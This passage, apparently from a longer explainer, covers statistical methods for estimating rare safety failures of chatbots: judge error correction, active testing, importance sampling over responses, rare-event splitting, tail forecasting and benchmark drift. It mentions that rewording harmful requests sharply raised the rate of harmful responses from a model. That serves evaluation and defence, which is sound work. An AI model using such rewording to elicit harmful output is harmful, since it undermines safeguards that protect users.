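Among a million views with a true prevalence of 0.1%, a judge that catches every violation but has a false positive rate of 0.1% correctly flags 1,000 views and wrongly flags 999. About half its detections are false, and it reports about twice the true prevalence. If it catches only 90% of violations, it flags 900 correctly and 999 wrongly, so its estimate is still 90% too high. Missing a tenth of violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth of the true prevalence, whereas the relative error from false positives grows as prevalence falls. At a prevalence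 of 0.01%, the same judge would report about eleven times the true figure if it missed nothing.

Pinterest therefore writes its judge's instructions to minimise false positives, as long as the judge still catches enough violations. It can also solve the equation for θ, which gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (θ_L − f)/(r − f)

In the second example, the prevalence from the judge's labels is 0.1899%, and the correction gives (0.1899% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%. The correction requires accurate values of r and f. If people check 10,000 safe items and find 10 false positives, the estimate of f is 0.1% with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, about a third of the prevalence being measured. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that prevalence takes about 100,000 safe items. If the estimate of f is higher than the uncorrected prevalence, the corrected prevalence is negative.

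Because the correction adds this uncertainty, Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues recommend the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the judge's bias is large enough to be mistaken for a real change. They estimate r and f from a random part of the same weighted sample, because a judge may make more mistakes on risky or popular posts than on a convenient set of test cases.

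*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) tests estimators that use constraints derived from the data to restrict the possible answers. On a dataset of toxic comments, the constraints made the estimates less variable but slightly biased. This bias was negligible compared with the bias that can result from treating the judge's labels as correct.

Oversampling makes individual false positives easier to notice. If a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% labels the 1,000 unflagged conversations in the detector example, it mislabels one as a failure on average. That one error counts as 98 failures and raises the estimate from 0.15% to about 0.25%. The average bias is no worse than in a uniform sample, but it comes mostly from one or two conversations, which a person can easily check. Similarly, when its estimate changes suddenly, Pinterest sends the violating posts that most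 influenced the result to experts.

### Active testing

Pinterest calculates each day's sampling probabilities before it labels anything. Active testing draws items one at a time, and each new label can change the probabilities for the next draw. Labeled items cannot be drawn again, so the pool also shrinks with each draw. Dividing each result by the probability of its draw is therefore not enough to correct for the oversampling.

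Farquhar and colleagues solve this by splitting the pool before each draw. The builder already knows the results for the labelled items and has to estimate only the rest. Let Lᵢ be the loss on item i, which is uᵢ for safe and unsafe verdicts but can also be a graded score. If draw m picks an item iₘ with probability qₘ, then

aₘ = Lᵢₘ/(Nqₘ) + (1/N) × (sum of the losses already observed)

The first term equals, on average, the unlabelled items' contribution to the pool's failure rate. The second is the exact contribution of the labelled items. Each aₘ is therefore an unbiased estimate of that rate.

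A plain average of these estimates gives too much weight to early draws. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, combines them so that an item's average weight does not depend on when the builder drew it. For M labels,

R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘLᵢₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

Before draw m, N − m + 1 items remain. If the builder draws uniformly, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), so the last bracket is zero and every weight is 1. Otherwise, items that were more likely than average to be drawn get weights below 1, and less likely items get weights above 1. In the detector example, if the flagged and unflagged groups each have half the chance of supplying the first draw, a flagged conversation drawn first gets a weight of 0.06 and an unflagged one gets 1.94. If the builder labels the entire pool, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is exact.

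LURE is unbiased for any probabilities above zero, but its precision depends on choosing them well. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, note that sampling in proportion to the true loss would give the exact answer from a single label, but this requires knowing the losses in advance. They therefore train a surrogate model to predict the correct labels, use its predictions to calculate the tested model's expected loss on each item, and sample in proportion to that. They also set a minimum probability for every item so that one bad prediction cannot produce an enormous weight.

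On image classifiers, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling for two simpler datasets and about half as many for the harder CIFAR-100. The surrogate, a group of separately trained networks, identified many of the tested model's confident mistakes, which have the largest effect on the estimate. The tested model's own uncertainty predicted these mistakes poorly, and in one experiment sampling by that uncertainty was worse than uniform sampling.

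The loss in these experiments was a graded score based on the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. For yes-or-no safety verdicts, sampling in proportion to expected loss can be no better than uniform sampling, as the division of labels in the detector example showed. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the square root of the expected squared loss. For a verdict of 0 or 1, this is the √fᵢ derived above.

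### Gains on language models

Retraining a surrogate after each label would take a lot of compute for large language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead show a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and use it as a fixed surrogate. Their main experiment tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text classification datasets, one of which consists of posts from a white supremacist forum, labelled for hate speech. They counted the labels in the surrogate's prompt towards the budget for a fair comparison with uniform sampling.

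For budgets of up to 400 labels, LURE's squared error was typically 32% lower than that of uniform sampling. Since the squared error of a uniform sample is inversely proportional to its size, LURE needs about a third fewer labels for the same error. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked for the model ten times its size. Sampling by the surrogate's uncertainty, without first running the tested model on the whole pool, worked well too. With this method, a chatbot builder would need to generate responses only for the sampled prompts.

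Active testing did badly in one case, when the larger surrogate guided the evaluation of the larger model on film reviews, because some gold labels were wrong. Of the 45 reviews with the highest loss for the tested model, 75% were mislabeled. When the surrogate and the tested model are both confidently right about an item, it is unlikely to be selected, so it gets a large weight. If its gold label is wrong, that weight multiplies a large loss, much like a false positive among the unflagged conversations. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem.

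Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that LURE did not beat uniform sampling when models write out full answers. They adapted it in two ways, and both failed on all four of their benchmarks. Their explanation is that the surrogate is often confident about items that the tested model finds difficult, and the large weights on these items dominate the estimate. They therefore sample from groups:

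1. A smaller model answers every question 10 times.
2. Questions to which it always gives the same answer form one group. The researchers divide the rest into four groups according to how much the meaning of the answers varies.
3. Each group receives labels in proportion to Nₕ(√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75), where pₕ is the average share of answers that match the most common answer.
4. Within each group, the researchers draw questions at random and weight the results by the size of the group.

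The square root in step 3 replaces the σₕ of Neyman allocation, which is unknown until everything is labelled. On the four benchmarks, the method needed 15.0% to 28.0% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision, with an average reduction of 22.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 under uniform sampling.

Allocating the samples better among the groups would add little. In a more detailed test on one benchmark, the method's squared error was 83.7% of uniform sampling's, and an allocation based on the true standard deviations would have reduced this only to 82.8%. The groups limit the gain because each still mixes questions the tested model gets right with questions it gets wrong.

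The constant 0.75 also keeps the method close to uniform sampling. Since √(p(1 − p)) is at most 0.5, no group can be sampled more than 1.67 times as heavily as another. This avoids large weights and suits benchmarks on which models often fail, but not ones on which unsafe outputs are rare. With the true failure rates in the detector example, the formula would give the flagged group 53 of the 2,000 labels instead of 695, and the relative standard error would be 47% instead of 20%. A safety benchmark would need a much smaller constant. Liu and colleagues also tested only questions whose answers a program can check, and they consider open-ended responses an unsolved problem.

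### Starting from a cheap judge's verdicts

A builder may also have an inexpensive judge that can label the whole pool. Prediction-powered active testing, the method of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, uses these labels in the estimate as well as in the sampling. Let L̃ᵢ be the loss on item i according to the cheap judge, and R̃ its average over the pool. The estimate is

R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘ(Lᵢₘ − λ(L̃ᵢₘ − R̃))

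where the vₘ are LURE's weights and λ controls how much the estimate relies on the cheap judge. With λ = 0 this is LURE. With λ = 1 it is roughly the cheap judge's failure rate plus a correction for the errors that the expensive labels reveal. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap judge is poor. The method samples most heavily where the cheap judge's verdict is likely to leave a large error.

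The cheap judge helps only if it adds information that the sampling has not already used. In the detector example, its verdict is the same for every conversation within a group, so subtracting it does not change the spread within the groups. The result would again be 0.15% with the same standard error. A graded risk score could help, because it separates likely from unlikely failures within each group.

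Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested their method with 500 labels on four datasets of numerical predictions and two of images. Its median squared error was lower than uniform sampling's on all six, except on one image dataset, where it matched uniform sampling when λ = 1. Its confidence intervals were also narrower, and they reached their intended 90% coverage with no more labels than uniform sampling needed. None of the tests involved language models.

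Uniform sampling beat ordinary LURE on both image datasets. One was CIFAR-100, where Kossen and colleagues had found that LURE halved the number of labels needed. The two experiments used different classifiers and different surrogates, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suspect that their own surrogate predicted the losses poorly. LURE's advantage evidently depends on the surrogate, so a benchmark builder cannot assume it.

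The surrogate also has to distinguish between items. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that, for yes-or-no labels, active sampling gains little over random sampling if the cheap judge is equally accurate on every item, because no item is then a better use of an expensive label than another.

### System disagreement as a sampling score

Disagreement between systems is an excellent sampling score for comparing them. Suppose a cheap signal identifies exactly the 100 conversations on which A and B disagree. The builder labels both systems' responses to these and to 1,900 randomly chosen others. A and B always get the same verdict on the others, so the estimated difference between their failure rates equals the true difference of 0.02 percentage points. A uniform sample of 2,000 would estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.07 points. *Active Comparison of Prediction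 Models*, by Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, describes how to choose a sampling distribution that compares two models as confidently as possible within a fixed labelling budget.

The same sample is much less useful for estimating A's own failure rate. It includes all 60 of the failures that only A has, but each shared failure it finds counts as about 53. The standard error is 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for a uniform sample, and the true rate is 0.16%. Disagreement helps a little because it identifies the failures that only A has, but it gives no information about the shared ones.

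Sampling by disagreement between older systems can increase the variance of the estimate for a new one. One version of system C fails on 400 conversations, and A and B agree on all of them. If a disagreement score flags 2,000 conversations that include none of these failures, and the builder again labels 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations, the flagged half of the sample contains no failures. The standard error is then 0.20 points, compared with 0.14 for a uniform sample of 2,000. The estimate is still unbiased, unlike C's perfect score on the disputed items alone.

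Measures that count only disagreement also ignore uncertainty that the models share, so they give a low sampling probability to some items that contribute heavily to the failure rate. Kossen and colleagues found that sampling by mutual information did worse than sampling by the tested model's total uncertainty. Mutual information has the same formula as the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Rubinstein and colleagues use to choose items.

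Disagreement works better when it involves the system being tested. Berrada and colleagues sample by the cross-entropy between the surrogate's and the tested model's predictions, which is high where the tested model is likely to be wrong according to the surrogate's predictions. This works well if the surrogate is usually right when the two differ. If both models confidently make the same error, the item gets a low score. A surrogate from a different family may avoid some of these shared errors. In one of Kossen and colleagues' experiments, a simple random forest guided the evaluation of a neural network better than other neural networks did.

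A builder who does not know how well the score works can limit the increase in variance by drawing part of the sample uniformly from the whole pool. If half the draws are uniform, every item has at least half the chance of selection that it would have in a fully uniform sample. In the worst case, the variance roughly doubles and the standard error rises by about 41%, as happened with C. If only a tenth of the draws are uniform, the variance can be ten times that of a fully uniform sample.

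## Rare but severe failures

Suppose systems A and B share a severe failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of 100,000 conversations, the size of the invented pool, has only a 1% chance of containing the failure. A set of items on which A and B disagree is also unlikely to contain it. The builder discards the conversation if both systems fail on it, or if the failure depends on chance and both happen to respond safely.

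Lucky passes like this may be common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests. They compared each model's single most likely response with 10,000 randomly generated ones:

| Model | Harmful most likely response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
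| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge labelled the responses and may have flagged some safe ones as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, a model that never failed would still seem to fail on 63% of the requests. OLMo seemed to fail on only 17.9%, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than one in 10,000, at least on its responses.

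If two models each respond harmfully to a request once in 1,000 tries, and a benchmark builder runs each model once, their responses have only a 0.2% chance of disagreeing, so a disagreement-based set will almost always leave the request out.

### How many clean trials a bound requires

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could be. If the true rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

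(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model produces no failures on n independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For example, a perfect score on the 1,000 prompts in one of AILuminate's hazard categories is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, three times the threshold for the benchmark's top grade.

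To show that a failure occurs less than once in ten million conversations, a builder needs 3/0.0000001, or 30 million, trials without a failure. This is 23 times the number of conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed. If exactly one trial fails, the builder needs about 4.7/0.0000001, or 47 million, trials in total.

These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles, and restoring it takes 60 million trials with no detected failures. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, people have to check about 3,000 false alarms among the 30 million responses.

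A benchmark builder who knows which requests are dangerous needs far fewer trials. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 asks for help with a chemical weapon. If a system responds safely to all 300 requests in a random sample of these, its failure rate on them is at most 1%, with about 95% confidence. At that rate, such requests cause at most one failure in ten million conversations. This is a strong argument for testing severe harms separately.

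However, the 300 trials don't measure failures on other requests. Likewise, if a detector flags 1% of conversations, the builder still needs nearly 30 million clean trials from the other 99%, unless separate evidence shows that the detector misses very little.

### The limits that OpenAI and Meta state

OpenAI says it does not expect its deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model, to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

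Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more cases than measuring a known one, because the auditors have to notice it. Before examining GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to find it reliably. They assumed they would catch any kind that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 responses, and that there were at most 10 new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing any of them below 5%, they allowed a 0.5% risk for each.

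The resulting threshold is 0.00286%, or about one response in 35,000. At that rate, a sample of this size contains 20 cases on average. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. Even if the assumptions hold, a product that gives ten million responses a day could have an undiscovered failure that occurs more than 200 times a day.

To find rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations oversample likely failures and weight the results, though this would not help with risks that old conversations rarely bring out.

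Meta publishes only a 95% upper limit for violations that people view very rarely. Its example is a limit of 0.04% (4 views in 10,000) for terrorist propaganda. A simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would give the same limit by the rule of three. Meta's actual samples are more complicated because the company oversamples places where some kinds of violation are more likely.

Reporting an upper limit is more honest than reporting a rate of zero, but the limit is of little use for tracking progress. If the limit is 0.04%, the true rate could be just below that or a thousand times lower. Meta notes that a limit may move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in what people see.

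### Adding severity to the score

So far, every failure has counted the same. To account for severity, a builder can multiply each failure by a harm figure hᵢ, which turns the weighted failure rate into expected harm:

H = Σ wᵢhᵢuᵢ

Suppose a minor failure occurs once in 1,000 cases and has a harm of 1, so its expected harm is 0.001 per case. A severe failure occurs once in a million cases. Whether it matters more depends entirely on its harm figure:

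| Harm of the severe failure | Its expected harm | Compared with the minor failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | A tenth as much |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | The same |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | Ten times as much |

Testing the system can't show whether 100 or 10,000 is the right figure, so two experts could agree on every label and failure rate and still disagree about which failure to fix first.

Expected harm is also hard to measure when most of it comes from rare cases. If the severe failure has a harm figure of 10,000, the two failures have a combined expected harm of 0.011. A random sample of 100,000 cases contains about 100 minor failures but has a 90% chance of containing no severe ones, in which case the estimate is about 0.001, less than a tenth of the true value. If the sample contains one severe failure, the estimate is about 0.101, nine times the true value.

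A severity-weighted average still has the advantage of giving a single number for choosing between systems, and it makes the builder state how much worse one failure is than another. An unweighted failure rate also implies an answer, which is that all failures are equally bad. In the next example, chatbot Y has five times as many minor failures as chatbot X but a tenth as many severe ones:

| Chatbot | Minor failures | Severe failures | Expected harm if a severe failure counts 1,000 | Expected harm if it counts 10,000 |
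|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0020 | 0.0110 |
| Y | 5 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0051 | 0.0060 |

X looks better with the lower harm figure and Y with the higher one. The order changes at a figure of about 4,400.

Reporting a separate score for each level of severity avoids having to decide how much worse a severe failure is than a minor one. Readers can see that X is better on minor failures and Y on severe ones, and can apply their own weights. Separate scores also show where evidence is limited, because there may be only an upper bound on the rate of severe failures but a precise rate for minor ones. But a buyer who must choose between X and Y still has to decide how much more a severe failure matters.

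A pass/fail requirement suits harms that good performance elsewhere should not offset. With a severity-weighted average, a developer could offset a slightly higher risk of catastrophe by removing many minor failures. A pass/fail requirement prevents this, but a badly written one is easier to pass on a smaller test. If the rule is "no severe failures", a system that fails severely once in 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 items and a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000.

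The requirement should therefore apply to the upper bound on the failure rate. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a system needs at least 30,000 trials without a failure. This rule will sometimes reject good systems. A system that fails once in 100,000 cases has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. The builder can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures in a longer test.

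For catastrophic harms, the most defensible approach is a separate score with a requirement on its upper bound, because it doesn't depend on a disputed harm figure or a lucky sample. An average works better for failures of similar severity, where plausible harm figures differ less and no single case dominates the result.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

A failure can be rare because few people send the prompt that causes it, or because the system seldom responds badly to a common prompt. If f(x) is the share of conversations with prompt x, and p(x) is the chance of an unsafe response to it, the overall failure rate is

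Σ f(x)p(x)

A prompt that occurs once in a million conversations and always causes a failure adds one in a million to the frequency-weighted failure rate. A prompt that occurs once in 100 conversations and causes a failure once in 10,000 responses adds the same amount.

The two cases need different tests. For the rare prompt, the builder needs a wider range of prompts, and a single response is enough once the right prompt is in the set. The common prompt is probably in the set already, but one response to it has a 99.99% chance of being safe, so the builder needs many responses to that same prompt.

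Either risk can also grow after release. Someone who wants the unsafe response to the common prompt can keep asking, and has a 63% chance of getting it within 10,000 tries. A rare prompt may spread once people learn it works. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives this as a reason to study failures that are too rare to matter under normal use.

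Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a very small language model produce a particular next word or word fragment. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would rarely have found a case.

The best methods used importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event and corrects for this with weights. Wu and Hilton also fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated it to the rare event. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. They remain interested in it because it can give an estimate without finding any input that causes the event, while importance sampling fails if it finds none.

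Another approach breaks a small probability into larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version called adaptive multilevel splitting. If L₁ to L_K are increasing levels of a score s, and L_K is the level that counts as the rare event, then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_{K−1})

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the same idea to measure how often prompts make models repeat themselves endlessly or write extremely long responses. They start with 1,000 random prompts, keep the 10% with the highest scores, generate similar prompts that score at least as high, and repeat. For severe repetition by the model Qwen3-14B, three such steps and a final share of 41% gave

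0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.00041

This took 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling would have shown the behaviour in only one or two responses out of that many. In four comparisons, the average estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals from ordinary sampling.

The method requires a graded score, because a judge that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" provides no intermediate levels. The probability applies only to the chosen prompts, which in this study were strings of 40 word fragments generated from random numbers. Using a different small model to define the fragments changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

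### Importance sampling over responses

For a rare response to a known prompt, the 2026 paper on tail risks also uses importance sampling, but over responses instead of prompts. The responses come from a proposal model, a modified copy of the tested model that gives unsafe responses more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives response x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For k responses from the proposal, the estimated probability of an unsafe response is

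Q̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ)p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q works like inverse-probability weighting in a sample of conversations. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every unsafe response that the tested model can.

Suppose the tested model responds unsafely once in 10,000 tries and the proposal responds unsafely half the time. In the ideal case, the ratio of a response's probability under the tested model to its probability under the proposal is the same for every unsafe response, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 250 of 500 responses from the proposal are unsafe, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is the tested model's true rate. Sampling 500 responses directly from the tested model would have only about a 5% chance of finding any unsafe response.

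In the paper's tests on harmful requests, sycophancy and made-up facts, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The researchers report that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Their reference values came from 10,000 responses per prompt, drawn by ordinary sampling. At that probability, 10,000 responses contain only one unsafe response on average, so the comparison is weak evidence about accuracy for the rarest failures. One of the paper's estimates is five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

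An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to a slightly different prompt. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. When the researchers sampled 100 ordinary responses per request from Llama 3.1 8B, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful response. This rose to 61% when they replaced each request with its rewording that had the highest estimate.

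### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can give a badly misleading estimate if the proposal rarely produces one kind of unsafe response. Suppose the tested model produces two kinds, with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.00009. The proposal produces the first kind often but the second only once in 100,000 samples, so each response of the second kind has a weight of 9.

In 500 tries, the proposal has a 99.5% chance of producing none of the second kind. The estimate is then about 0.00001, a tenth of the true probability. In the other 0.5% of cases, the estimate is about 0.018, 180 times too high. A builder who runs the method once will therefore almost certainly get an estimate that is too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

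In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They generated a billion responses from a small Qwen model to measure the true probabilities of simple behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. They then compared ways of building a proposal on 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

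The number of responses needed for an accurate estimate is roughly

e^D/q(S)

Here q(S) is the share of the proposal's responses that show the behaviour. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the proposal covers the ways the tested model shows the behaviour. D is 0 if the proposal produces them in the same proportions as the tested model. If half the proposal's responses show the behaviour, a D of 5 requires about 300 responses and a D of 15 requires about 6.5 million.

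Xun and colleagues made each estimate from 960 responses. Of 4,968 proposals that showed the behaviour often enough to count, 1,394 needed fewer than 960 by this formula, and their median estimate was only about 7% too low. The estimates for most of the other proposals were also too low, with larger errors for proposals that needed more responses.

The proposals that took the least compute to build had typical errors of about 20- to 90-fold. The best ones, copies of the model trained on real examples of the behaviour, were still off by a factor of three or four on average. Building one took up to about four million runs of the model. That many ordinary responses would include about 40 cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tries, enough to estimate its probability with a relative standard error of 16%. Importance sampling is therefore worthwhile only if a good proposal takes little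 compute to build or the builder can reuse it for many prompts.

Xun and colleagues report much less encouraging results than the tail-risk paper. Their adaptation of that paper's kind of proposal produced the behaviour often enough on only 12 of the 21 tasks. Success depended more on the type of behaviour than on how rare it was. The method may work better for refusals and sycophancy, which the tail-risk paper studied, than for arbitrary behaviours. A builder should check it on failures common enough to measure directly before trusting it on rarer ones.

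Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare events without a proposal. Their method generates many responses from the tested model at once, pausing at intervals to sort the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end badly. It then copies some of the responses that seem more likely to end badly and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to compensate.

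Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses look harmless and two look worrying. The method might continue with 50 of each kind. The 50 harmless ones then share a weight of 0.98, and the 50 worrying ones share 0.02, which is 0.0004 each. If five of the worrying ones turn out to be unsafe and none of the harmless ones do, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

Poor sorting does not bias the estimate, but it may save nothing. The builder can also reuse the responses if the definition of "unsafe" changes, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may miss failures under the new one. As tested, both methods require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually do not have.

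### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A developer who has tested 1,000 requests may want to know what will happen with 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest requests in the small sample. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities help them forecast even if every response in the test was safe.

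They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). If S(ψ) is the share of requests with a score above ψ, extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 0.1% have one of at least 0.1%. The factor is then 0.75, which gives these forecasts:

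| Riskiest request in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this forecasting method on Claude models from 2024 with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The method fits a curve to the ten highest scores in a sample. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

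A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but the forecast can still warn a developer about a failure that the test did not produce. The developer should also consider the total risk, because many small probabilities add up. The chance of at least one failure in n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 500,000 requests has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, this chance is over 99%, although no single request looks dangerous.

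Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 responses per request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, and for the riskiest request they were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

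Importance sampling could replace both the fixed sentence and the repeated sampling. The tail-risk paper used its estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the random split put rewordings of the same 309 requests in both groups, so the task was easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had measured. They believe the method would extend to billions, but checking this would cost too much. They also assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the test. But attackers change their requests when one approach fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a product, so the riskiest request after release may be of a kind missing from the sample.

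## Using the same set on later models

Developers usually run an evaluation set on each new model and compare its score with those of earlier models. The meaning of the score can change even when the items stay the same, especially if the builder chose the items because earlier models failed on them. The Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI calls its Production Benchmarks, have this problem.

### From a saturated set to a difficult one

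OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks because its models had almost stopped failing on an older set of requests for disallowed content. The company calls this saturation, meaning a test no longer shows meaningful differences between models. According to eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'*, most of OpenAI's models scored about 0.99 out of 1 for declining harmful prompts.

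Suppose two models fail on 1% and 0.5% of the prompts in a saturated set. With 400 prompts, that is about four failures and two, a difference chance could easily produce. If a harder set of 400 prompts raises both rates twentyfold, the models fail on about 80 and 40 prompts, and chance is unlikely to explain the twofold difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced that the company would soon publish only the harder set. The new conversations cover several languages, and most have many turns. OpenAI described them as "representative of production data" but also as deliberately more challenging. A reader could easily have taken the quoted phrase to mean that the failure rates were close to those in ordinary use.

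By March 2026 the description had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the conversations as "challenging examples from production data" and explains that the company built the set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. It adds that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI kept this wording in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) in April and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. The September card also warns against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change. An October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still has a section on challenging prompts.

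### Converting the score into a real failure rate

A builder could try to correct for a set's difficulty by dividing the score by a fixed number. OpenAI does this in a test of gender stereotypes, which compares a model's responses to users with typically male and typically female names. The test uses more than 600 prompts that often drew biased responses from an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by 10.

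This correction is accurate only if the selected prompts are harder than ordinary ones by the same factor for every later model. We can check a similar assumption on the Production Benchmarks, because both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have scores and production rates. In the table, the divisor is GPT-5.2's failure rate on the set divided by its rate in production. Dividing GPT-5.4's score by it gives a predicted production rate. Production rates are per 100,000 turns.

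| Category | GPT-5.2, set | GPT-5.2, production | Divisor | GPT-5.4, set | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% | 56.0 | 339 | 21.0% | 61.9 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 7.3% | 17.9 | 408 | 5.7% | 14.0 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.5% | 25.0 | 100 | 2.9% | 29.0 | 15.9 |

The prediction for harassment is nearly right, but those for hate and violent wrongdoing are in the wrong direction. The real rate for hate more than doubled instead of falling, and the rate for violent wrongdoing fell by more than a third instead of rising. The small changes on the set may be due to chance, since OpenAI reports significant improvements only for non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. The mix of production traffic may also have changed. Either way, failure rates in use changed substantially while scores on the set stayed nearly constant. This fits the prompts'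 poor record at predicting larger changes (54% correct, compared with 92% for the simulation).

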